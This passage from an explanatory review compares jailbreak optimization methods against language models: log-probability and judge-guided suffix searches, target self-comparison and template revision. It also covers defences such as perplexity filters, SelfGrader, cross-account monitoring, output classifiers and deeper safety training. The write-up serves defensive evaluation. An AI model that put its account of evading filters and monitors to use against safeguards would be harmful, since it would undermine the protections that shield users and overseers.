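The undefended 95% on Llama 3 differs slightly from the 92% in the ablation. Llama Guard removed the method's advantage on both models. It checks the finished reply, so changing the opening doesn't protect the attacker. TAP's success rate fell much less, perhaps because its successful replies were less explicit and the filter missed them, but the study doesn't test this. The remaining differences of nine and two requests out of 100 are small enough to be due to chance.

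SmoothLLM barely affected the likelihood-based attack, even though the attack includes an optimized suffix. Much of this may be due to the attack's template, which is ordinary text and should withstand small changes better than the suffix.

### Asking the target which prompt is closer

A target that returns only text can still provide information about its own likely reply. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made a random change to a prompt's suffix, showed the target both versions, and asked which was more likely to get a reply with a particular kind of opening. They kept the change if the target chose the new version.

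The researchers used 50 AdvBench requests and a budget of 200 queries, starting from the model-specific templates of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini judged the replies. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same group's log-probability search on the models where this was possible.

| Target | Before any search | Log-probability search | Target's own comparisons | Average queries for comparisons |
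|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

Both searches reached 100% on three models, so those results can't show which signal was more informative. Their results differed only on GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an opening such as "Sure" may trigger the model's defences, while a request to compare two prompts looks harmless.

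That could explain why the model will make the comparison, but the finished prompt has to get past the same defences whichever search produced it. Truncation is at least as plausible an explanation. "Sure" was often missing from the top 20 tokens on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, and if the same was true of GPT-4.1 mini, the log-probability search would often have had no score to improve.

Repeated attempts may also have contributed. The starting prompts already worked on 28% of requests. If every changed prompt had an independent 28% chance of success, an unguided search would need 3.6 attempts on average, not far from the reported 4.9 queries. Requests differ in difficulty, so this estimate overstates how well unguided attempts would do. It also doesn't explain the Llama 3.1 70B result, where the starting success rate was zero. Testing a version that accepted changes at random would have shown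 how much the comparisons added.

The researchers tested the signal on images using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose probabilities they could read. They gradually altered a picture of a dog so that the model would stop recognizing it. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, it almost always answered 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to show the small improvements a search relies on.

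When asked to compare two pictures, the judge gave answers that followed the real difference in probability fairly well. It wrongly preferred the new picture only when the two were close in probability. More often, it rejected a new picture that was better, which slows a search but doesn't misdirect it.

Even so, the comparisons contained less information than the probabilities. In attacks on 57 images with 1,000 queries each, log-probabilities had a success rate of 82.5% on this model, and comparisons had 47.4%. On GPT-4o mini, the rates were 87.7% and 50.8%. The gap was much smaller for prompt injection, at one test case out of 56 on each of two models. Comparisons succeeded on 87.5% of cases and log-probabilities on 85.7% with GPT-4o mini, while the rates with GPT-4o were 75.0% and 76.8%.

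The method fails if the target model refuses to compare candidates or is unable to. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, although it did compare prompt injections. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, always chose the first picture, even after the researchers swapped the order. The starting text also affected the success rate on some models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 100% to 78% when the search began with a random suffix instead of a template, but on Llama 3.1 70B it stayed at 100%.

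The target's prediction of its own behaviour needs only text, as a judge score does. It also concerns what the target would do next, as a likelihood score does, so it can in principle separate two prompts that both get refusals. But the prediction can be wrong, whereas a log-probability comes directly from the calculation that produces the reply.

A comparison also doesn't show how large an improvement is. If one change raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.000001 to 0.02 and another raises it from 0.02 to 0.03, the target gives the same answer both times. Because there is no number to store, returning to an earlier prompt during a search requires a new comparison.

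### Using likelihood to search and a judge to stop

A program can also use both scores. It can choose among thousands of suffixes with likelihood scores, which take little compute, and call a judge only when a prompt looks ready. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind that also revises the template.

Each round starts with a suffix search that raises the log-probability of "Sure". The target then writes a full reply, and GPT-4o mini rates it. The program stops when a rating is above 8 out of 10 or after ten rounds. Otherwise, another model reads several failed replies, describes what went wrong, and adds instructions to the template for the next round. In the detective example, replies might begin with "Sure" and then discuss the novel without spoilers, so the next template would ask the model not to do that.

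The suffix search and the template revisions affect different parts of the success probability. Wang and colleagues found that a revised template raised the starting log-probability of "Sure" on Llama 2 70B from about −12 to −10, making the word about seven times as likely. Among Llama 2 7B replies with a compliant opening, it also raised the share that succeeded from 70% to 88%. A likelihood score for "Sure" would not measure that second improvement.

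They tested the parts separately on 50 HarmBench requests and measured success with the HarmBench classifier, which had played no part in the search.

| Target | Template revisions alone | Suffix search alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88% | 78% | 90% |

Combining the revised template with the suffix search gave the most consistent results, but not always the best. On Llama 3.1 70B, the suffix search did better with the original template than with the revised one. On Gemma 2, revising the template was nearly enough by itself, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 rarely refused outright under attack but often failed to answer.

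The number of queries also varied widely. On Llama 3 8B, template revisions alone used 45 queries per request, the full method about 5,400, and suffix search alone about 47,800. The 45 queries returned full replies, so they took more compute than 45 first-token scores, but a longer run might still have found more successes. The judge decided when to stop in the suffix-only version too, so the table doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

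Running the two kinds of search one after the other worked less well than alternating between them. On Llama 2 7B, PAIR followed by a suffix search reached 32% and TAP followed by a suffix search reached 36%, compared with 88% for alternating rounds. In the sequential versions, the prompt from PAIR or TAP stayed fixed even if the suffix search failed.

Likelihood scores can also reduce the risk of stopping at a false positive, because they allow fewer calls to the judge, though they can't correct its mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, checking ten failed replies instead of 50 lowers the chance of accepting at least one from 69% to 21%, if the errors are independent.

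### The same search with different scores

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the score and keep the search the same. Xu and colleagues ran GCG with its usual fixed target and with the judge-based reward from Geisler and colleagues. They attacked AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and in one test they tried to make a shopping agent choose the wrong product. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, the judge-based reward raised the average success rate from 37.5% to 50.6% on a set of harmful tasks, from 30% to 47% on prompt injections, and from 0% to 6.7% on shopping.

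This favours using a judge, but the reward version still ranks candidate prompts by log-probability. It also needs extra replies at each step, so it uses more compute for the same number of steps.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner substitution in *ECHO*. Their search makes small word-level edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, swapping two neighbouring words or asking for more detail. It normally keeps the prompts whose replies get the highest harmfulness ratings from HarmSig, a small model they trained on ratings from three larger ones. They replaced HarmSig's score with three others and tested each version on Llama 2 7B with 100 AdvBench requests.

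| Score guiding the search | Success rate, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% |
| Share of the request's key words found in the reply | 2% |
| Log-probability of "Sure, here is" | 8% |
| HarmSig's rating of the reply | 59% |

The random version is a control that the other studies lack, and it shows that unguided edits achieve almost nothing. The likelihood version did only slightly better, and it was no faster than the HarmSig version, as both took about 82 seconds per request. The random version took 74 seconds, which suggests that the program generated full replies whichever score it used. A likelihood search that skipped those replies could therefore be much faster.

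The gap may not be this large in general. Wu and colleagues had tuned the frequency of each kind of edit to maximize HarmSig's ratings, and the likelihood version used the same frequencies. Its target phrase may also have lacked Llama 2's usual leading space.

How each version chooses its final prompt may matter even more. The HarmSig version reads the reply to every prompt it tries, up to 1,000 per request, and can submit the one with the best reply. The likelihood version submits the prompt with the best opening score, even if an earlier prompt produced a full answer. Part of the 51-point gap could therefore come from this choice, as most of the gain did with RAILS.

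The type of search made almost as much difference as the score. With HarmSig guiding each search, the one that sometimes accepted worse prompts succeeded on 5% of requests, the one that always continued from the single best prompt on 21%, and the one that kept ten prompts at a time on 48%. Comparing scores on one search procedure may therefore tell us little about how they compare on another. Readable edits often change what the model writes, so a judge can rate the difference, but a random token in a suffix may leave the refusal word for word the same and change only the probabilities.

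Human raters agreed closely with the classifier on 200 replies from the HarmSig version, but those replies came from two other models. Nobody checked replies from the likelihood version, so the human ratings support the classifier but don't test the comparison between the two versions.

Sabbaghi and colleagues provide evidence in the other direction. Their loss-guided rewriting outperformed PAIR and TAP, which use no such loss. All three methods write readable prompts, so they are more comparable than a random suffix and a rewritten request. But the loss-guided method also used separate models for explaining and revising, so the loss may not be the only reason it did better.

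### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would run the same search several times, changing only how it chooses which prompts to keep. The versions should include random choice, the log-probability of "Sure", distance from the refusal distribution, a judge's rating and the target's own comparisons. Another version could combine likelihood with the judge's rating.

Every version would start from the same text and use the same method of proposing changes, though the proposals would differ after the first few steps because each score would keep different prompts. The researchers would need to tune the method's settings without using any of the competing scores. They should also repeat the experiment with random tokens and with readable rewrites, and with starting prompts that always get refusals and ones that already get partial answers. Otherwise the search setup could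 determine which score does better.

The test should compare the scores under two budgets. An equal number of queries would show which score is more useful per attempt, while equal spending, including the cost of the judge's tokens, would show which is more practical. A likelihood search might do worse with equal queries but better with equal spending, because the same money covers more attempts.

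Each version should then use its own score to select the same number of prompts, and the target should generate new responses to them. For a second set of results, one independent judge could select from every version's saved prompts. Comparing the two sets would separate how well a score guides the search from how well it selects the final prompts.

People would rate the final replies without knowing which version produced them. They would need to see a random sample of all replies, including those the automated judges had rejected, so that the study could count the judges' misses as well as their false positives. With 100 requests per version and success rates near 50%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point lead could easily be chance. With 400 requests per version, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

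Some of the requests could ask for harmless secrets, such as the ending of an unpublished detective novel that the researchers have given the model and told it to protect. The raters would then know the correct answer and would count a reply that confidently named the wrong culprit as a failure.

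## What the findings mean for defending models

A defender can interrupt a likelihood-guided search by hiding the log-probabilities, blocking the altered prompt, detecting the stream of similar queries, stopping a harmful reply before it reaches the user, or training the model so that a compliant opening no longer leads to compliance. The evidence for these measures varies in quality, and little of it comes from tests in which the attacker could use log-probabilities to guide the search.

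### Withholding or coarsening log-probabilities

If an interface stops returning log-probabilities, an attacker can no longer read a prompt's score directly, and estimating that score by sampling can take thousands of replies.

Withholding log-probabilities is still only a partial defence. Judge-guided searches don't need them, and the comparisons by Zhang, Ding and colleagues also worked on Claude models using only text output.

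Withholding log-probabilities also has a downside for ordinary users. A company that sorts customer emails with a language model might accept a label automatically when its probability is above 0.95 and send the rest to staff. This is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a probability of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. The company needs the probabilities to check this. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that also use token logits to judge how far to trust an answer. Without log-probabilities, outside safety researchers can't run likelihood-guided tests on the models people use.

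Users without access to log-probabilities have other ways to estimate whether an answer is correct. Zhang, Ding and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than simple log-probability measures, although it depended on the phrasing of the question and was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Agreement between several sampled answers also predicts correctness but requires more queries. It is unclear how much users lose overall without log-probabilities.

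Rounding log-probabilities is a poor compromise because it spoils calibration before it hides the large gains that guide an attacker's search. Suppose a provider rounds to the nearest 0.5. An email label with a probability of 0.80 has a log-probability of −0.22, which rounds to 0, so the label looks certain. But in the earlier search on the detective-novel model, the first useful change raised the log-probability of "Sure" from −7.0 to −4.1, and after rounding it would still rise from −7.0 to −4.0. Rounding does hide the small gains late in a search.

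A provider could return only the probability of the token the model chose. That would work well for the email company and would hide the probability of "Sure" when the model refuses, but it would still reveal how certain the model was of its refusal. The provider could instead withhold probabilities only when the model refuses. This would make little difference to most businesses, but researchers who study over-refusal need those probabilities.

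### Filters on the prompt

A perplexity filter uses log-probabilities for defence. It measures how improbable the prompt itself is:

perplexity = *e*^(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A plain question whose tokens have an average log-probability of −3 has a perplexity of about 20, while a string of random tokens averaging −9 has a perplexity of about 8,100. The filter therefore targets the random-looking suffixes that GCG and random search produce.

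Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested filters on Llama 3 8B against six kinds of attack. The table gives the share of attack prompts that each filter let through.

| Filter | GCG suffixes | Manual jailbreaks | Disguised requests | Multi-turn attacks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Llama Guard | 38% | 56.2% | 84% | 99.8% | 70.1% |
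| WildGuard | 2% | 3.3% | 50% | 96.2% | 39.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 0.8% | 36% | 72.7% | 24.1% |
| SelfGrader | 2% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The perplexity filter stopped only 38% of the GCG prompts and none of the other attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to a threshold set on outside data. Better tuning might therefore catch more suffixes, but a fluent rewrite has ordinary perplexity, so the filter cannot detect it. The other filters are language models that classify the request a prompt contains. Of these, WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped nearly all the suffixes but let through most of the attacks spread over several turns.

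Filters also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows real user traffic over ten months and finds that a detector trained once eventually fails as jailbreaks change. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of benign requests.

### Grading prompts with token logits

SelfGrader, the last filter in the table, reads the same kind of numbers that an attacker would. It asks a guard model, by default the target model itself, to grade a prompt's maliciousness from 0 to 100. The software doesn't wait for a written grade. It takes the logits of the 101 number tokens at the first position, turns them into probabilities with softmax, keeps the 20 likeliest and calculates the average grade *M*. A second query grades how benign the prompt is, which gives *B*. The final score is:

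score = ½ × *M* + ½ × (100 − *B*)

By default, SelfGrader blocks a prompt that scores above 50. Suppose a policy protects the endings of detective novels, and a reader asks how long the last chapter is. The guard splits its maliciousness grade evenly between 70 and 50, so *M* is 60, which would be enough to block the question on its own. If *B* is 88, the score is 30 + 6 = 36, and the question goes through.

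Without the second query, false alarms on harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 29.3%. The guard also needs graded example prompts, which show it how to apply the scale. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed these examples, 70.3% of attack prompts got through. The fine scale helped too, since a version with only two grades let through 11.1%.

The filter cut the attack success rate from 9.98% to 0.11%. Llama 3 already refused nine in ten of these attacks without it, so the share of prompts that passed the filter, 2.5%, is a better measure of how well the filter works. It was weakest on translated requests, of which 11.8% passed. Grading took 0.77 seconds, almost as long as the 0.86 seconds recorded for the target model alone.

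Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a random search for suffixes that would make a guard return an "allow" verdict. Llama Guard let through 47.1% of the resulting prompts, another guard called SelfDefend let through 29.2%, and SelfGrader let through none. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one search method against small open models. A developer with a very different policy may also have to write new graded examples.

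A developer can use SelfGrader while withholding log-probabilities from the public, because the developer can always read its own model's logits. A customer who builds on an interface that returns only text would have to run a separate open model as the guard.

### Watching for the search itself

A suffix search sends hundreds or thousands of prompts that differ by a few tokens. Each may look like a single failed request, but the pattern is easy to see when the prompts are viewed together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of up to 400, and classifies them together. This improved detection, assuming the provider can trace all the queries to one user.

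Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that looks for attacks across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score, converts the text into a numerical representation of its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

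The monitor is designed to catch cyberattacks divided among many accounts. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. In a stream of 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones, that rate means false alarms in about 400 conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. A provider would probably want such an alarm to trigger a closer check before refusing anyone, especially since many legitimate businesses send thousands of prompts built on one template.

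In Brown and colleagues' study, six testers attacked the monitor for two months. Unexpectedly, it flagged their jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants. A suffix search reuses far more of its own text, so it should be easier to spot, although the study did not test one.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran an automated search that could see only whether a classifier had blocked each prompt. The search took about 660,000 queries to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The queries cost only about $330 and $210 respectively, so price alone would not deter a determined attacker, but that many queries would be easy to notice. UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans and expects that ordinary accounts would have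 been banned. It recommends monitoring across interactions, and both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

A short search leaves fewer queries for monitoring to analyze. Searches in the comparisons by Zhang, Ding and colleagues averaged between 5 and 80 queries on the models in the earlier table, and some judge-guided methods were limited to 10.

### Classifiers that read the reply

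An output classifier examines what the model has written, regardless of whether the reply opens with "Sure" or "Sorry". The log-probability of "Sure" is the same whether or not the classifier will block what follows, so it gives the search no information about the classifier. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Llama Guard cut their attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 95% to 36%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report more modest results. GCG succeeded on 13% of requests to Llama 3 with no defence. The rate fell to 9% when Llama Guard checked the replies, 5% with WildGuard and 4% with GuardReasoner.

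Anthropic's classifiers are stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one model that checks prompts and another that checks replies as they are generated, and lists GCG among the attacks that the second model mitigates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation needed by adding a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. The probe smooths its scores over successive tokens, so its verdict depends on a run of text rather than one word.

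Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute, relative to the first system | Refusals on real traffic |
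|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Reply read together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if these occurred independently, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Experts working outside the bounty programme found such attacks on the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

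### Safety training beyond the first tokens

Deeper training makes the attacker's score a weaker predictor of harmful replies, though the attacker can still compute it. The extra training by Qi and colleagues cut the rate of harmful continuations after five prefilled tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. If a search raised the probability of such an opening to 0.9 (a log-probability of −0.11) on both versions of the model, the opening would lead to a harmful reply 38% of the time on the original and 2.5% on the retrained one.

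The same gap affects a developer's own tests. A red team that tracks only the target loss might conclude that the retraining achieved nothing, so it should also measure how often a compliant opening leads to a real answer.

Developers of current models report gains from training but give fewer details. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase. A refusal rate can't show whether the training changed how the model behaves after the opening of a response or only made the opening refusal firmer.

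### How deployed safeguards fare

The broadest recent comparison is the July 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard* from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and combined them into 1,500 prompts, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an expert. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

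| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random prompts | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert prompts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's prompts qualified as universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one. Most of the randomly found jailbreaks worked in just one domain.

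The zeros are impressive, but FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Finding none in 1,000 random prompts is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.3%. FAR.AI's evaluators also tend to miss real successes. At the 23.6% miss rate in the earlier table of judges, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%.

None of these attacks used a likelihood-guided search. FAR.AI excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses or internals, such as GCG, because these methods were too resource-intensive to run across the whole test. FAR.AI notes that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Its "random search" samples fixed prompts at random and doesn't use a score to improve them.

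Other evidence on Claude Fable 5 is also fairly reassuring. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. None produced a universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four families of automated attack against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than the overall averages suggested. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak and acknowledged that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests.

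FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own tests. The two evaluations used different attacks and different measures of success, which may explain the gap. OpenAI also runs classifiers alongside its models, and these may contribute to the gap by blocking replies that the model itself would have given.

The bug bounty relied on human testers, and UK AISI's search used only one piece of feedback, whether a prompt was blocked. Outsiders could not have scored prompts on Claude's own log-probabilities, since Anthropic doesn't return them. Developers can run likelihood-guided searches on their own models, and OpenAI mentions "intensive automated red-teaming", but the public results above don't establish how well current frontier models would resist a likelihood-guided search.

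### What a safety evaluation should disclose

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sets a good example by specifying that the attacker writes to the model directly, gets one query, and sees text but no weights, gradients or logits. Readers therefore don't have to guess whether "black-box" access includes log-probabilities. Reports of success rates should also list the defences that were running. When OpenAI described UK AISI's tests of its biological safeguards, it disclosed that the testers had access to prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and that it had switched off some protections for them.

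An evaluation should report the number of queries per request and the total, including queries used to develop the template and those on requests that failed, because a model that withstands 200 queries may not withstand 10,000. For a likelihood-guided search, it should also report which token or phrase was scored, how many alternatives the interface returned, and the template's success rate before any search.

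An evaluation needs to report the judge's error rates, preferably for each model and subject, as FAR.AI does. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* also calls for judging the model by the same criteria with and without an attack. Otherwise, a change of judge can be mistaken for a change in safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) states its threat model and gives its assessment standard a version number, so later tests can refer to the same version.

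Repeated attempts can change a result considerably. In UK AISI's first test against Anthropic's classifiers, answers averaged 25.5% on a scoring guide for technical detail, but taking the best of 50 attempts at each question raised the score to 39.9%. A report should give both the average and the best-of-several score, along with how much results vary between independent runs of the search.

Counting jailbreaks also gives a trivial success the same weight as a dangerous one. Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The successful prompts don't have to be public. FAR.AI, for example, leaves operational details out of its public report and gives the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers.

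For the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels, an adequate disclosure might read: "We saw the 20 most likely first tokens and scored 'Sure'. We used up to 10,000 queries on each of 100 novels, with the developer's output classifier switched on. The template alone obtained 4 endings, and the full search obtained 31, 35 and 28 in three independent runs. We generated one new reply to each final prompt, and two people who knew the endings checked every reply."
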